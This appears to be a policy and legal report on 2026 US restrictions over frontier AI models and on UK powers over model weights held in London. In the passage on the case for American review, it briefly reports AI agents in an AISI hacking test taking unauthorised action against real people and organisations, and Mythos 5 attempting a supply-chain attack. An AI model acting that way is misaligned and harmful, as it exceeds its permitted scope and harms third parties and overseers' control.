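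Google could apply an order to its staff more precisely than Anthropic applied one to its customers. British employers have to check that staff have the right to work, so Google already knows a good deal about their nationality. It could cut off foreign persons and let Americans keep their access. But most of DeepMind's roughly 2,000 UK staff are presumably foreign persons, and the lab could do little without them. Sorting staff by nationality might also break British discrimination law, and ministers might try to stop Google from complying with the order.

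Locking out DeepMind's foreign staff would halt a large part of the research behind one of America's leading models, so Commerce has a good reason not to copy the June letter word for word. An order that exempted them from the start, as Lutnick did for Mythos 5 on 26 June, would be far easier for Google to accept. The London lab would then depend on an exemption that the Commerce Secretary could withdraw.

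No such letter to Google has become public. The letters are confidential, so this is weak evidence that none exists, but an order that interrupted a major product would be hard to hide. If Google received one, it could challenge the order on the same grounds as Legion, and it has far more money for lawyers. It would probably still comply first, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving an order it called disproportionate.

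US officials may be able to get companies to cooperate without sending another letter. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". As RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* puts it, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". A request to Google would not be legally binding, but the company would know what BIS had done to Anthropic.

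## The 2026 US request to withhold new models from British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI, the British government's testing body, until American officials had reviewed them. No legal order became public, and within three weeks a newspaper reported that the White House had dropped the request. The request resembled a voluntary arrangement that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. Ten days after that, the Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic.

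### The executive order of 2 June

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do. A president cannot use one to impose duties on a private company without legal authority, and Trump did not try to here. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several departments to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers within 60 days.

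Under the framework, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests of how well models can hack to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model qualifies while still building it. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

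The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. AISI wants access in the same period. If Google finished a model on 1 March for launch on 10 April, and the US government took its full 30 days first, AISI would have ten days for its own tests instead of 40. Trump's order does not mention foreign governments, and the partners it describes would help to protect critical infrastructure, so they seem more likely to be power companies than a British testing agency.

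Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This gives companies limited protection because it applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export controls. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" and described it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already signed testing agreements with the government in May, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

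In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but its executives pointed out that there was no voluntary framework yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

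According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* insisted that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That was legally correct unless the Commerce Department had sent a company an export letter.

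On 4 August officials met technology executives to finalise the review process. It would cover only closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) lists Google among the main developers of such models. It was unclear whether the White House would publish the details of the process.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

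Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, on 1 September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI did not get to test the model before launch, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

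On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Politico had relied on a senior administration official and one other person, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), so the British confirmation considerably strengthens the report.

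The administration official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official also justified the request to Politico by saying that the developers are American and that the White House had treated every new frontier model this way. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra the week it launched in early September, so the policy can't have kept AISI away from every new model. American officials may have finished with Astra by then, or they may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

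It is also unclear when the White House made the request. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, and Politico reported only that the company appeared to have agreed so far. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. AISI could presumably use those models as a customer once they were on sale, but it would have missed the chance to test them before launch, and customers do not normally get versions without safeguards.

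AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. He had no legal power to demand access. In the summer the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Reuters that AISI saw almost every frontier model before deployment under voluntary agreements. Narayan added that the government would look at regulation if that became a better way to keep its insight into the technology.

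### The case for an American review first

A model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. If American officials get the model first, they can find and repair the flaws in their own networks while few other people have it. Each extra organisation with access increases the risk that a spy will steal the model or a careless tester will leak it.

AISI has had a serious accident of its own. During a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). On 1 October it described security improvements to its tests. An American security adviser could reasonably have cited the accident as a reason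 for the request, though the official who spoke to Politico gave a different one.

These are good reasons to set strict conditions on British testing, but weaker reasons to delay it. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones and need the same repairs. The two governments' institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Testing at the same time would do the United States little harm if AISI kept its findings secret until both countries had made their repairs.

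### The reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reports that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher attributes the change to private lobbying by Narayan. The White House appears to have published neither the request nor its withdrawal, so it could repeat the request without changing any rule.

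AISI's later work with OpenAI fits the report. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, 2026). AISI ran them with their cyber safeguards disabled, which must have required OpenAI's help. But results published after a model's launch do not prove that testers had access before launch.

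There is less evidence that Anthropic's cooperation has fully recovered. AISI's list of posts up to late October includes no test of Mythos 5.1, and in December the institute still described testing other labs' models on Zero Energy as something it expected to do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says vetted organisations can use the newer model and mentions no rule that they must be American, so AISI might have access without having published anything.

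### Whether the request applied to Google DeepMind

The September reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind first appears in coverage of the reversal. Butcher's summary of The Telegraph's article lists it with the other two as a company whose models AISI could test again. Reuters's summary of the same article refers to "developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic", which could include Google.

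The official's explanation would cover Google, an American company that releases frontier models. But there is no good evidence that Google received the request or withheld a model because of it. Most likely, the White House had a general policy and first applied it to the two companies with launches that month. Butcher's list may just name the big labs that work with AISI.

### A model built partly in London

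As reported, the September request concerned sharing models with a British government body and placed no limit on the companies' own foreign staff. If the White House made the same request to Google about a version of Gemini that a team in King's Cross had helped to design, a British researcher at DeepMind could still test whether the model can break into a power company's network, but AISI's testers would have no access to it.

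Google could comply without breaking British law. It promised AISI priority access in a 2025 memorandum with the UK, but the memorandum is not legally binding, and no British statute gives AISI a right to test a private company's model. The researcher's nationality and the London team's share of the work would make the refusal more embarrassing for ministers but would not give them a legal claim.

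If the researcher sent AISI a copy of the model, they would break Google's confidentiality rules and possibly computer misuse law. British employment law protects whistleblowers who disclose certain crimes or dangers in the right way, but it would rarely protect someone who handed over an entire model. The reports describe a limit on sharing models and do not mention test results, so Google might still be able to give ministers a summary of its own results, though AISI would then have to trust Google's tests.

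A request can cover work that an export order might not, such as a model that Google trained at Waltham Cross and never stored in the United States. The White House only has to persuade Google's executives in California, who control access to the model wherever its weights are stored.

Britain would have less time to prepare. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If testers first see such a model on launch day, the NCSC can warn organisations only after customers have the model, though usually with its safeguards on.

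### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). This went further than the request to withhold models from British testers, because it concerned research inside the companies. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

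The two companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Neither the reported request nor the joint statement appears to set a separate rule for staff outside the United States, but a restriction to a small team would still affect London. If coordination with the NSA involved classified information, the team's members would need American security clearances, which the US government generally grants only to its own citizens. A British cryptographer at Anthropic's London office could then lose the work even if no rule mentioned Britain. Google is not among the companies named in the report.

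### Why companies comply

The June export order gave OpenAI its most obvious reason to comply. Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks, and the White House approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6 within a fortnight of the order. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* presents the order as the background to the request. Its source said OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos, so OpenAI had good reason to expect similar treatment if it refused. Delaying a launch by a few weeks is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product that customers already rely on.

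Companies also want things from the government. While Anthropic was keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI, it was asking officials to let more foreign organisations use the model, and a quarrel over British testers might have delayed their access. Companies that take part in the June framework also get benefits such as early warning that the NSA considers a model dangerous and a say in which partners get it first.

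Refusing AISI, by contrast, carries no legal penalty. A developer loses some free expert testing and some goodwill in London, where it may want planning permission or public contracts. If ministers could fine a company for withholding a model, it would have to weigh the American request against a British legal duty.

Some executives may agree that their own government should test new models first. Neither company has explained its decision. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The cryptography episode suggests that the companies do not accept every request in full, at least in public.

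### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these requests with legal duties. Three major proposals were before its members on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

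American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). But a statute can apply to a case with foreign elements if the conduct it focuses on happens in America. A duty to get approval before release focuses on the release, so Google would need approval to launch Gemini in the United States even if the whole team had worked in King's Cross.

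It is harder to tell whether duties that focus on research would apply to the London lab, and much would depend on the definition of "developer". DeepMind Technologies is a separate English company, and a bill aimed at whoever trains a model in the United States might not cover it. Congress could close that gap by making Alphabet liable for violations by its London lab. Since 2012 it has used a similar rule for Iran, which bars foreign subsidiaries of American companies from most business with the country and penalizes the parent company for violations.

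| Proposed duty or power | If it applies to the company everywhere | If it applies only to activity in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | Google needs approval to launch a London-built model in any country | Google needs approval for the American launch |
| Power to block a dangerous model (all three) | The regulator can stop a release in Britain too | The regulator can stop the release in America |
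| Evaluators inside the company (SAFE AI Act draft) | Google must open its London work to them | They see London's work only where it passes through American offices or computers |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities (SAFE AI Act draft) | Training at Waltham Cross counts | Google might escape the limit by training in Britain |
| Liability for harm (SAFE AI Act draft) | Victims abroad may be able to sue | Victims in America can probably sue, wherever Google built the model |

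The choice would make little practical difference to a London lab for duties tied to a release, because Google would be very unlikely to build a flagship model that it could not sell in its home market. It would matter much more for research and for models that Google uses only internally.

Evaluators would also need British permission to use any legal powers in King's Cross, and Congress cannot change that. The two countries have solved this problem in accounting, where American inspectors examine British audit firms under an arrangement with the UK regulator. Without a similar arrangement for AI, the evaluators could work from Mountain View and require Google to show them the London team's files on its shared systems.

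## UK powers over moving model weights out of London

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models by treating that access as an export. Britain has two laws that could restrict transfers of model weights from a London lab to its American parent. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (NSI Act), ministers can block or attach conditions to deals that give someone control of a company or an asset. UK export controls apply to sending certain technology abroad, whoever owns it. Ministers do not appear to have used either law to keep an AI model in the country.

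### Buying an AI company

The NSI Act applies when someone gains control of an organisation or an asset, which the Act calls a trigger event. A buyer needs advance approval if the company does certain work in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, and the buyer's shares or votes rise above 25%, rise above 50% or reach 75%. The same rule applies to a buyer who gains enough votes to pass or block the company's resolutions. A purchase made without this approval is void.

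The *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021) regulations set out the sectors, and cover a company only if it does the listed work in the UK. The AI entry covers research and product development for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, and for cyber security. It doesn't mention language models. Google DeepMind would almost certainly qualify anyway, because it works on robots and on finding software flaws, but a start-up that trained models only to write advertisements might not.

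The duty to notify applies to both American and British buyers. If another American company bought Anthropic, it would also gain control of Anthropic's UK company, so it would probably need British approval first.

The UK Government consulted on new sector definitions between July and October 2025. According to its response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), it plans to limit the AI entry to companies that create or modify AI systems, excluding those that only use other companies' products. Some of the 25 responses on AI contained requests for a threshold based on computing power, but the government did not include one in its list of changes. It also plans to cover all data centres run by third parties, regardless of size, so the sale of a small data centre that held a lab's weights could need approval.

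A company must currently notify the government of some purchases even when buyer and seller belong to the same group. The government intends to exempt certain internal reorganisations, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). All these changes need new regulations. Those for the sector changes were still pending in late September, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, and none appear to have taken effect since.

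### Why Google's 2014 purchase is out of reach

Google would have to notify the government if it were buying DeepMind today, but ministers cannot reopen the 2014 deal. To start a full review, they must issue a call-in notice within six months of learning about a trigger event and within five years of the event. For DeepMind, the five years ended in 2019, before the Act existed. The five-year limit does not apply if a buyer broke the duty to notify, but that duty began only on 4 January 2022.

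Google already controls at least 75% of DeepMind Technologies, so it has no further threshold to cross. But each newly trained model is a new asset, and a deal over it can be a new trigger event.

The 2023 merger with Google Brain is a harder case. If it moved rights from one company to another, the five-year period runs until 2028. Ministers presumably learned of the merger when Google announced it, so the six-month period has probably expired. A government lawyer could argue that learning of the merger did not make ministers aware of a particular transfer within it.

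### Control of information

The Act covers ideas, information and techniques that have economic value, and its examples include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. These assets can be anywhere in the world, provided someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply goods or services to people there. Model weights on a server in Oregon therefore qualify if researchers in King's Cross use them.

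A person gains control of such an asset by acquiring a right or interest in it that lets them use it, or direct its use, more than they could before. "Use" includes changing, selling and destroying the asset. No percentage threshold applies, and buyers have no duty to notify. Ministers could make notification mandatory for certain kinds of asset by regulation but have not done so.

They can still call in a deal that nobody has notified, before or after it takes place, if they reasonably suspect a trigger event and a possible risk to national security. The government's published policy is to do this much less often for assets than for companies, but the policy does not limit the power. Since May 2024, official guidance has warned that investment out of the UK can count as an acquisition if it transfers technology, intellectual property and expertise, according to Ashurst's *Quickguide UK National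 Security and Investment control regime*.

After a call-in, ministers have 30 working days to decide. They can extend this by 45 working days, and then further if the buyer agrees. During the review, they can make an interim order to stop the parties from completing the deal. To make a final order, they must find it more likely than not that there is a trigger event and a resulting risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate.

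Ministers can also demand documents, including from companies abroad that do business in the UK. They could require Google to produce its private contracts on who owns its models if they needed them to decide whether to call in a transfer.

### The University of Manchester's licence

The clearest example of this power over intangible technology involves a licensing deal at the University of Manchester. Researchers there had developed SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, camera chips that process images inside the sensor, which helps robots react quickly. The university agreed to license the technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company, so that it could develop, make and sell products.

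On 20 July 2022 the business secretary blocked the deal. The UK Government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) states that granting a licence was itself a trigger event. It gives as reasons that the technology had both civil and military uses and could be used to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten the UK, and that this risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to the buyer. The order bound both the university and the company.

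This was the first deal that ministers blocked under the Act, and the parties did not have to notify the government of it, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). The university had referred it voluntarily. The military use was easy to show because the researchers had mentioned reconnaissance in a funding proposal, according to Alston & Bird's *Sending a signal* (2022).

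Ministers changed the order six months later. The UK Government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) clarified the university's obligations towards its employees and let it share the technology in some circumstances if the Secretary of State agreed. The ban on the licence remained. This suggests the first version had caused difficulties for people who worked with the technology daily. An order over a model would probably cause more difficulties, since hundreds of researchers in several countries may use the same weights.

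Ministers have used the power over know-how since then. In August 2025 they stopped the British company Versarien from transferring graphene technology to a joint venture with a Chinese partner. The UK Government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025) extended the ban to assets that Versarien could obtain through its contacts in British industry and universities. Ministers had revoked the order by February 2026. On 23 November 2026 they made a final order over rights to digital radio know-how that companies, including one from the Chinese group Hytera, had sought, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition by Simcomm Science & Technology Co., Limited* (2026).

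All three cases involved a Chinese buyer that did not already own the British organisation. They establish that a licence or a transfer of know-how can be a trigger event, but they are weak evidence of how ministers would treat a transfer to an American parent.

### Conditions on American buyers

Ministers do intervene in American purchases. Buyers with American links were involved in 23% of the deals called in during the year to March 2026, according to RUSI, compared with 30% for China and 52% for the UK itself. (One deal can count under several countries.)

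In September 2025 ministers approved the American company IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, a British maker of quantum computers. Before the decision, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *UK Set to Review Acquisition of Quantum Startup on National Security Grounds* (2025) expected officials to consider whether the company's intellectual property could move to the United States and become subject to American export controls. A minister could have the same worry about an AI model developed in King's Cross.

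The UK Government approved IonQ's acquisition of Oxford Ionics on conditions set out in *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025). IonQ must keep current and future generations of Oxford Ionics' quantum hardware in the UK so that government programmes can have it independently assessed. It must also keep the science, engineering and infrastructure functions in the UK, according to GovCon Exec's *UK Approves IonQ's $1B Acquisition of Oxford Ionics With Security Conditions*.

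Three months later, ministers put conditions on the sale of Oxford Nanoscience, which makes refrigerators for quantum computers, to an American-owned British company. The UK Government's *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited* (2025) shows that the order was addressed to both the British company and its parent, Quantum Design International. According to RUSI, the conditions include a requirement to keep manufacturing in, and supplying from, the UK.

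These conditions do more to protect Britain's access to a technology than to prevent its theft. Other orders have dealt with control and secrecy. Dechert describes one that put a government observer on the board of a Chinese-owned company's sensitive subsidiary. The law firm Katten lists information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property among the conditions buyers should expect.

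Ministers could combine the two approaches for a lab by requiring a working copy of the weights in Britain, background checks on everyone who can access it, and notice before anyone passes the model to another company. But the Act lets them impose such conditions only in response to a particular deal, not as a security standard for every London lab.

### How often ministers act, and the penalties

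The government reviewed 1,220 notified deals in the year to March 2026 and called in 54 of them, plus six that nobody had notified, according to the law firm Bristows. It issued nine final orders that year. Eight allowed the deal with conditions, and the ninth was the Versarien ban.

Breaching an order, or completing a purchase without required approval, can bring up to five years in prison. Ministers can also fine a business up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If they based the fine on Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion, the maximum would be $17.5 billion. In practice, the government found 42 possible cases of purchases completed without approval in 2025–26 and imposed no penalties, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

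Companies can challenge an order in court, but such challenges are hard to win. Ministers ordered the investment company LetterOne to sell the British broadband firm Upp. The High Court rejected LetterOne's challenge in 2024 and gave ministers considerable latitude in judging the security risk.

### UK export control

Export controls apply when technology moves, even if no one gains a new right to it. Britain's rules come mainly from the Export Control Order 2008 and a 2009 European regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU, which covers dual-use items (those with both civil and military uses). The Export Control Joint Unit, a government office, issues export licences.

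Emailing listed technology to someone abroad is an export, and so is putting it on a system where they can open it. UK law has no general exception for transfers between companies in the same group, so if an engineer in California opens a listed file stored in London, that is an export from the UK. Giving an Indian researcher access to the file in London is normally not an export, because the UK has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rules.

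The exporter must check whether the technology is on the UK's control lists. No entry appears to cover the weights of general-purpose AI models, and Britain has never had an equivalent of the 2025 American entry for weights. The lists define technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods, and software as a collection of programs. Model weights don't clearly fit either definition, though a lawyer could argue for either. Which definition applies makes little difference unless an entry covers what the model does.

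A specialised model might come under an existing entry on the dual-use list, which covers software "specially designed" to generate or deliver programs that break into computers. A company that trained a model only to write such programs would have good reason to apply for a licence. A general model that can also write them is much harder to fit into the entry, because its developer designed it for many other things. Software made specially for weapons comes under a separate military list.

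Even if a model is listed, its exporter might not need an individual licence to send it to California. A general licence lets registered exporters send most dual-use items to the United States and a few other allies without asking permission for each transfer, provided they keep records. It excludes some especially sensitive items and everything on the military list.

### Unlisted technology with a dangerous use

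An exporter may need a licence even for unlisted technology, depending on what the recipient will do with it. One such control covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. It applies if the exporter knows, or the government has told the exporter, that the item may be for such a use. An exporter who only suspects such a use must make enquiries or apply for a licence.

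This control has no exemption for allies. If DeepMind Technologies knew that Google would supply a new model to an American laboratory to help design nuclear warheads, it would probably need a British licence to send the weights. Ministers would likely grant the licence, but they could legally refuse.

The control on military uses is narrower. It covers countries under an arms embargo and, since 2022, China. It would not prevent a transfer to the Pentagon for conventional military work, but it could apply if a lab sent weights to California knowing they would go on to a Chinese weapons maker.

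The UK government's power to inform an exporter that it needs a licence resembles the American letter to Anthropic, but the permitted reasons are more limited. A minister who feared that the US government might cut off British access to a model could not use these controls to keep the weights in London.

To do that, ministers would probably have to add model weights to the UK's export control list. They can do so by order under the Export Control Act 2002, without a new Act of Parliament, as they did in 2024 for some quantum and semiconductor technologies. The order would need a purpose that the 2002 Act allows, such as preventing harm to the UK's security, and lawyers could dispute whether sending a model to a close ally causes such harm. The order could also restrict communication in the ordinary course of scientific research only as far as necessary. Google could therefore argue against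 a rule requiring a licence every time its two research teams exchanged a file.

### A transfer from London to California

Suppose Google trains a new version of Gemini at Waltham Cross, and DeepMind Technologies, a British company, owns the weights. DeepMind licenses Google LLC to run, modify and sell access to the model. It then copies the weights, a two-terabyte file, to California, which takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second.

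Under the NSI Act, the weights are a qualifying asset because they are valuable information that London researchers use. The ownership of DeepMind Technologies has not changed, so nobody has to notify the government of the licence, which is valid immediately. Ministers could intervene only by calling in the licence, which would require a trigger event.

Google LLC has certainly obtained a licence. Under section 10 of the Act, a parent that is already treated as holding a right still acquires it if something happens that would count as acquiring it for an outsider. This largely defeats an argument Google LLC's lawyers might make, that it has acquired nothing because the Act treats a company as already holding the rights of the companies in which it has a majority stake. The licence is also a new right, which did not exist until DeepMind Technologies granted it.

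It is less certain that Google LLC has gained *control*. It has done so only if the licence lets it use the weights, or direct their use, more than it could before. Google could argue that nothing has changed in practice, because it could already replace the directors of DeepMind Technologies and tell the company what to do with the model. Its engineers may also have already run the model on shared systems.

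Ministers would reply that English law treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate persons, so the parent does not own the subsidiary's property. Before the licence, Google LLC could retrain the model, sell access to it or pass it to the Pentagon only through the British company. Now it can do so on its own authority. The Act requires only that Google LLC can use the asset "to a greater extent" than before, so even a modest change could be enough.

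The ministers' argument seems somewhat stronger if it rests on Google LLC's own use of the model than on its power to direct the model's use, which it largely had already. No published court decision appears to settle the point. A judge would probably defer to ministers on the risk to national security but decide the meaning of "control" independently.

If the group's existing contracts already make Google LLC the owner of each model as soon as it exists, the later licence would give it no new rights. Ministers could argue instead that the trigger event was the model's creation, when Google LLC acquired a valuable right. Google would answer that it had created its own property and had not gained control of anyone else's.

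Ministers would also have to show a risk to national security. They could cite the June order against Anthropic as evidence that American ownership can suddenly interrupt British access. Google could point out that it has controlled the lab since 2014 without such an interruption, and that the London lab would be nearly useless to it if the lab were banned from sending it models. Requiring Google to keep a working copy in Britain would be much easier to defend as proportionate.

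Unless ministers heard about the plan beforehand, the weights would reach California before anyone could draft an interim order. A final order can apply to conduct abroad by a company that does business in the UK, as Google LLC almost certainly does, so ministers could still order it to delete the copy. They would have to enforce the order through fines and Google's British staff and assets.

Copying the file to California is an export, even between companies in the same group. But a general-purpose model does not appear to be on the UK's export control list, the United States is not under an arms embargo, and nothing suggests that Google wants this model for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, so DeepMind Technologies does not need an export licence. If ministers had added the weights to the list, the general licence for exports to the United States would probably cover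 them, unless the new rule excluded use of that licence.

Small changes to these facts can change which law applies.

| Change to the example | NSI Act | UK export control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Technologies licenses the weights to a sister company that has no control over it | Stronger case for a call-in, because the sister company could not direct the model's use before | Applies only if someone sends the weights abroad or makes them available there |
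| The weights have always been in Oregon, and DeepMind Technologies licenses them to Google LLC | Same dispute over control, because London researchers use the weights | No export of the weights from the UK |
| Google LLC already owns the weights and only moves the file from Waltham Cross | Probably no trigger event, because it gains no new right | Still an export, but no licence needed for an unlisted model with no prohibited use |
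| Alphabet sells DeepMind Technologies to another American company | Buyer needs approval in advance, and the sale is void without it | Applies only if technology leaves the UK |

Ministers could remove the uncertainty about parent companies by making regulations. The NSI Act lets them specify circumstances in which a person does not gain control of an asset, so they could exempt transfers within a group. The exemption now planned for internal reorganisations is only from compulsory notification, which has never applied to a licence of model weights.

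## The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its 2026 AI clause

Britain has no law that specifically requires AI developers to protect their model weights, and labs can ignore security advice from NPSA and the NCSC. The nearest route to a binding duty is the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the bill's *Explanatory Notes*. It updates 2018 regulations that set cyber security duties for several sectors. Its main purpose is to keep hospitals, power companies and water suppliers running during cyber attacks. A research lab would come under it only if the lab, or a company it depends on, provided a service the bill covers.

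### Whom the bill regulates

The 2018 regulations apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers (online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies). Parts of Google therefore already have duties under these rules. A minister defended the regulations' narrow scope in the House of Lords on 14 July 2026, saying "We regulate only where we must", according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

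The bill would extend cyber security rules to data centres, managed service providers and "critical suppliers", according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. In the version ministers introduced, the rules cover a data centre if its computers can draw at least one megawatt of power, or ten megawatts if a company runs it only for its own use. A managed service provider looks after another organisation's computer systems under a contract and connects to them to do so.

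Regulators would choose the critical suppliers one at a time. A supplier qualifies if it sells directly to a regulated company and relies on computer systems to do so, and if a failure of those systems could disrupt the regulated service badly enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life. The supplier can be based in any country.

Ministers could widen the scope later without a new Act. The bill lets them make regulations for other "essential activities", meaning activities that the economy or the daily functioning of society depends on. A future government could try to add the development of advanced AI models, but it would have to argue that society depends on that work continuing. That would be hard to argue for a research lab. British hospitals, for example, would run as usual if everyone at Google DeepMind stopped work for a week. The greater danger is that someone copies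 a model, which would not interrupt the research.

### What regulated companies must do

A regulated company must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the computer systems its service relies on. The law does not list the measures, so two companies with different risks can lawfully have different defences. Regulators publish guidance, inspect companies and decide whether each has done enough.

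The bill also requires faster incident reporting. A company would have to notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 4% of 2024 revenue would be $14 billion.

Google may not have to report a theft of weights. The 2018 regulations mostly concern incidents that interrupt a service, and copying a file doesn't interrupt one. The bill's test is broader, and the government broadened it again in the summer of 2026 by widening the data that companies must consider, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). A theft of customers' data from a cloud company would fit this test much more easily than a theft of the company's own research.

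### Whether a London lab fits

DeepMind's King's Cross offices do not supply power, water or medical care, and they are too small to count as a data centre. A server room that Google runs only for itself would have to reach ten megawatts to count, and DeepMind Technologies' total energy use averaged less than one megawatt in 2024.

DeepMind Technologies has customers within Alphabet, but designing and testing models for them is not the same as managing their computer systems, so the company is probably not a managed service provider. Another Google company presumably manages the systems that DeepMind's researchers use. If it does so under a contract with DeepMind, it might be a managed service provider on a literal reading. However, Parliament was thinking of outside contractors, and a regulator would have little reason to start with a company that serves only its own group.

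A regulator could also consider whether DeepMind Technologies is a critical supplier. If the lab sells research to the Google company that provides cloud computing in Britain, it supplies a regulated company directly. The regulator would then have to show that a failure of the lab's systems could seriously disrupt Google's cloud. Losing a research team's files would delay the next model, but customers could keep using the current one.

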